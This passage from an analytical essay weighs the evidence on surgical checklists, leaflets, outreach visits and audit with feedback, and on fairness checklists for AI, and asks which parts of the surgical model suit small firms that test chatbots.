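The post-surgical death rate fell by 16% in the South Carolina hospitals that completed the programme and rose by 6% in the others, though the rise may have been due to chance. Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* reports the gap between these two changes as a 22% reduction in the hospitals that completed the programme.

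The three results conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This range rules out the near-halving of deaths in the first study, but not the 16% fall in South Carolina. In the first study, the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been due to chance.

### Recorded use and actual use

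The figures showing that Ontario's hospitals used the checklist in well over 90% of operations came from the hospitals themselves. In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the 13 checklist items due before the first cut. Teams completed an average of four items and never completed all 13. Nearly every team confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, but they completed most of the other items much less often.

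A checklist can also improve records more than it improves care. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes one for urinary catheters in emergency departments. The share of catheters with a doctor's order on file rose from 43% to 63%, but the rise in appropriate use was small enough to be due to chance.

Even in the eight pilot hospitals, where researchers collected data on every patient, only 57% of patients got all six safety steps after the checklist was introduced, up from 34% before. A hospital can therefore benefit from partial use. But a record of "checklist completed" could mean anything from a real conversation to a ticked box, and a ticked box is only the first or second level of uptake.

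### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that the early studies were too weak and the checklist never worked very well. Comparing a hospital before and after a change cannot exclude other causes, and hospitals that complete a long voluntary programme may be improving in other ways. The South Carolina study partly addresses this, because death rates had followed similar trends in both groups before the programme. But the researchers grouped hospitals by whether they finished it. A hospital that dropped out because its managers kept leaving would be in the comparison group, and that turnover might also have harmed its patients.

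A randomised trial in Norway suggests that the checklist can reduce complications. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen and colleagues introduced it to surgical units at two hospitals in a random order, so units that had not yet started served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but that drop could be due to chance.

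Another plausible explanation for the Ontario result is that three months was too short for teams to change their habits. The eight pilot hospitals improved even though data collection resumed in the first week of use, but they had close support. A hospital that received only an instruction might well have needed longer.

Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that teams had probably not really used the checklist. Gawande made a similar point about South Carolina when he said that checklists will not reduce deaths if teams treat them "as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress (2017)). Both men had promoted checklists, and supporters of any method can explain away bad results by saying that people did not use it properly. However, Levy's observations show that teams do sometimes fail to use the checklist properly, and Urbach's team did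 not watch any operations.

The most likely explanation is that the checklist helps when teams use it, but many did not, and hospitals with fewer deaths to begin with had less to gain. We cannot tell from the studies how much each factor contributed in Ontario. Support may well matter, because the fourteen hospitals in South Carolina went through a process that PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes as multifaceted and as including a change in culture. But this is an inference, because nobody randomly assigned hospitals to either an instruction to use the checklist or a support programme.

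### Leaflets, visits and feedback

Medical researchers have also tested more general ways to pass on good practice, mostly to doctors. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has combined the results for three of them. The first is printed materials, such as guidelines and leaflets. The second is outreach visits, in which a trained person meets clinicians where they work, much as staff from the Regional Extension Centers helped with electronic records. The third is audit with feedback, which means measuring what clinicians do and showing them the results.

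| Method | Cochrane review | Median improvement | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | Giguère and colleagues (2020) | 4 percentage points | 1 to 9 |
| Outreach visits | O'Brien and colleagues (2007) | 5.6 percentage points | 3 to 9 |
| Audit with feedback | Ivers and colleagues (2025) | 2.7 percentage points | 0 to 8.6 |

If 60 of every 100 patients get the treatment that a guideline recommends, an improvement of 4 percentage points raises that to 64 and leaves 36 without it. In a health service that treats a million such patients a year, 40,000 more people would get the treatment, which easily justifies a leaflet, but nobody would notice the change in a single clinic with 50 such patients, where it means two more people treated.

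A median is also a poor predictor of any one attempt, because half of the results were better and half were worse. About a quarter of the results for audit with feedback showed no improvement or a decline. A few large successes raised the average in that review to 6.2 percentage points. Similarly, five trials with improvements of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 21 points would have a median of 3 and an average of 6.

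The figures do not show that leaflets work better than feedback, because the reviews cover different trials, in which researchers asked different people to make different changes, and because clinicians who already do well have little room to improve. Ivers and colleagues found that feedback tends to work better when it is about one person's own practice, compares that practice with the best performers', comes from a colleague the person knows and includes a specific plan.

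Most of what governments and coalitions have produced for AI is closest to printed materials. But a leaflet for doctors relies on years of medical training, and the owner of a bicycle-parts firm has no equivalent training in AI. Four percentage points may therefore be optimistic for a guide to testing a chatbot, unless the first instructions someone reads have more effect than one more guideline does for a doctor, and no trial has settled the question.

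### A fairness checklist designed by its users

Pilots used checklists long before surgeons did. Madaio and colleagues describe research on how pilots misused them, carried out after a series of airline crashes in the 1980s. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own way of working. Crews skipped items that seemed redundant, or combined several, and missed critical actions.

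To avoid this with AI, the researchers designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI at 12 technology companies. They first interviewed 14 of these people and wrote a draft based on existing checklists and research. In 27 workshops, participants suggested changes and marked which items would be easy or hard for their team. The final version covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it after launch.

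The participants asked for checklist items that fitted the points where their teams already paused. They also wanted examples and templates, like the guides WHO supplied with its 19 items. The items they found hardest were consulting the people a system affects and monitoring fairness after launch, which are also the tasks that fall most directly on a deployer.

Many participants hoped that a checklist would make it safer to raise a problem. One complained that anyone who spoke up became a nuisance because "there's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something". The surgical checklist gives nurses such a checkpoint, a fixed moment to voice a concern before the surgeon starts cutting.

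But the researchers concluded that surgery might be the wrong model. Surgical and aviation checklists mostly remind people of steps that experts agree on. In structural engineering, a checklist instead makes sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, some of which nobody can list in advance. The fairness checklist works the same way. It gives instructions such as "define fairness criteria" but sets no pass marks, partly because participants expected teams to game any number they had to meet. The engineering model suits AI better, but it has much less evidence behind it, because researchers know little about whether engineers' checklists work.

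Its instruction to define fairness also resembles the one in Britain's abandoned questionnaire. A team at a technology company can at least ask a data scientist what the options are. The *AI Fairness Checklist* gives some of the reasoning that short guides tend to leave out, for example that checking race and gender separately can hide harm to people in a particular combination of groups. It would still be of little use to a recruitment agency with six employees, none of whom can calculate the difference.

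### The work of adapting it

Teams using the checklist were told to adapt it to their own systems, but not how. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 people from seven organisations to adapt it while thinking aloud. Three of them had already used the checklist at work.

Participants first had to decide which items applied and add requirements from their own field, such as US patient privacy rules. They then had to turn each item into a task with a deadline and a person responsible. One participant loved an item about who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?"

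Most expected a project manager to adapt the checklist, but few were sure who would decide whether an item was complete. Some wanted to add the checklist to their existing privacy reviews because colleagues were tired of reviews. The researchers warn that fairness could then get lost among questions about privacy.

The effort had benefits. One participant, whose team discussed an ethics checklist at the start of each project, said the discussion made later decisions quicker because everyone could refer back to it. Another thought that after a few rounds people would remember the issues without the form. Copying somebody else's adapted version would save the work but lose these benefits, and it can introduce errors. In a case the paper cites, a team wrote documentation for one dataset and reused it for another that seemed similar, but it lacked sections the new dataset needed.

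These studies record what people thought of the checklist and how they would use it. Neither compared the faults teams found with and without it, so the AI checklist lacks evidence comparable to the Norwegian trial. Deng and colleagues call for researchers to introduce such tools into real workplaces and evaluate them there.

### Which parts of the surgical model suit AI

The surgical checklist was a reminder for trained people. An anaesthetist knows how to give antibiotics but may forget, whereas an employee who has never tested a chatbot needs to learn how. A surgical team also builds a habit by using its checklist several times a day, while a small firm may choose an AI system only once a year.

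Surgeons also had better grounds for the items on their checklist. Trials had already shown that giving antibiotics at the right time prevents infections, whereas experts on AI fairness still disagree about which measure of fairness to use.

AI systems also change faster than surgery does. The reasons for counting sponges will be the same in ten years, but a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot next week or give an email assistant new permissions. An AI checklist therefore needs a maintainer and an expiry date.

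The surgical format suits a few AI tasks quite well, where the answer is a fact and the right action is clear. At the letting agency, an employee could confirm every month that the assistant still cannot send email without approval and that it uses the agency's current deposit terms. She could do both without knowing how a language model works. A meeting, preferably one that includes somebody with relevant training, is a better place to judge whether a tool is fair to applicants.

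Researchers could also copy medicine's methods of evaluation, which might be cheaper to use for chatbots than for surgery. Detecting a fall in wrong answers from 11% to 7%, the same as the fall in surgical complications, would take about 800 answers in each group if the answers were independent. But answers from one chatbot tend to share faults, so the trial would need many firms, some given only a printed guide and others a guide and a visit. The researchers would have to put their own questions to each chatbot, because a firm's test records could be as misleading as the records at the hospital Levy and colleagues observed.
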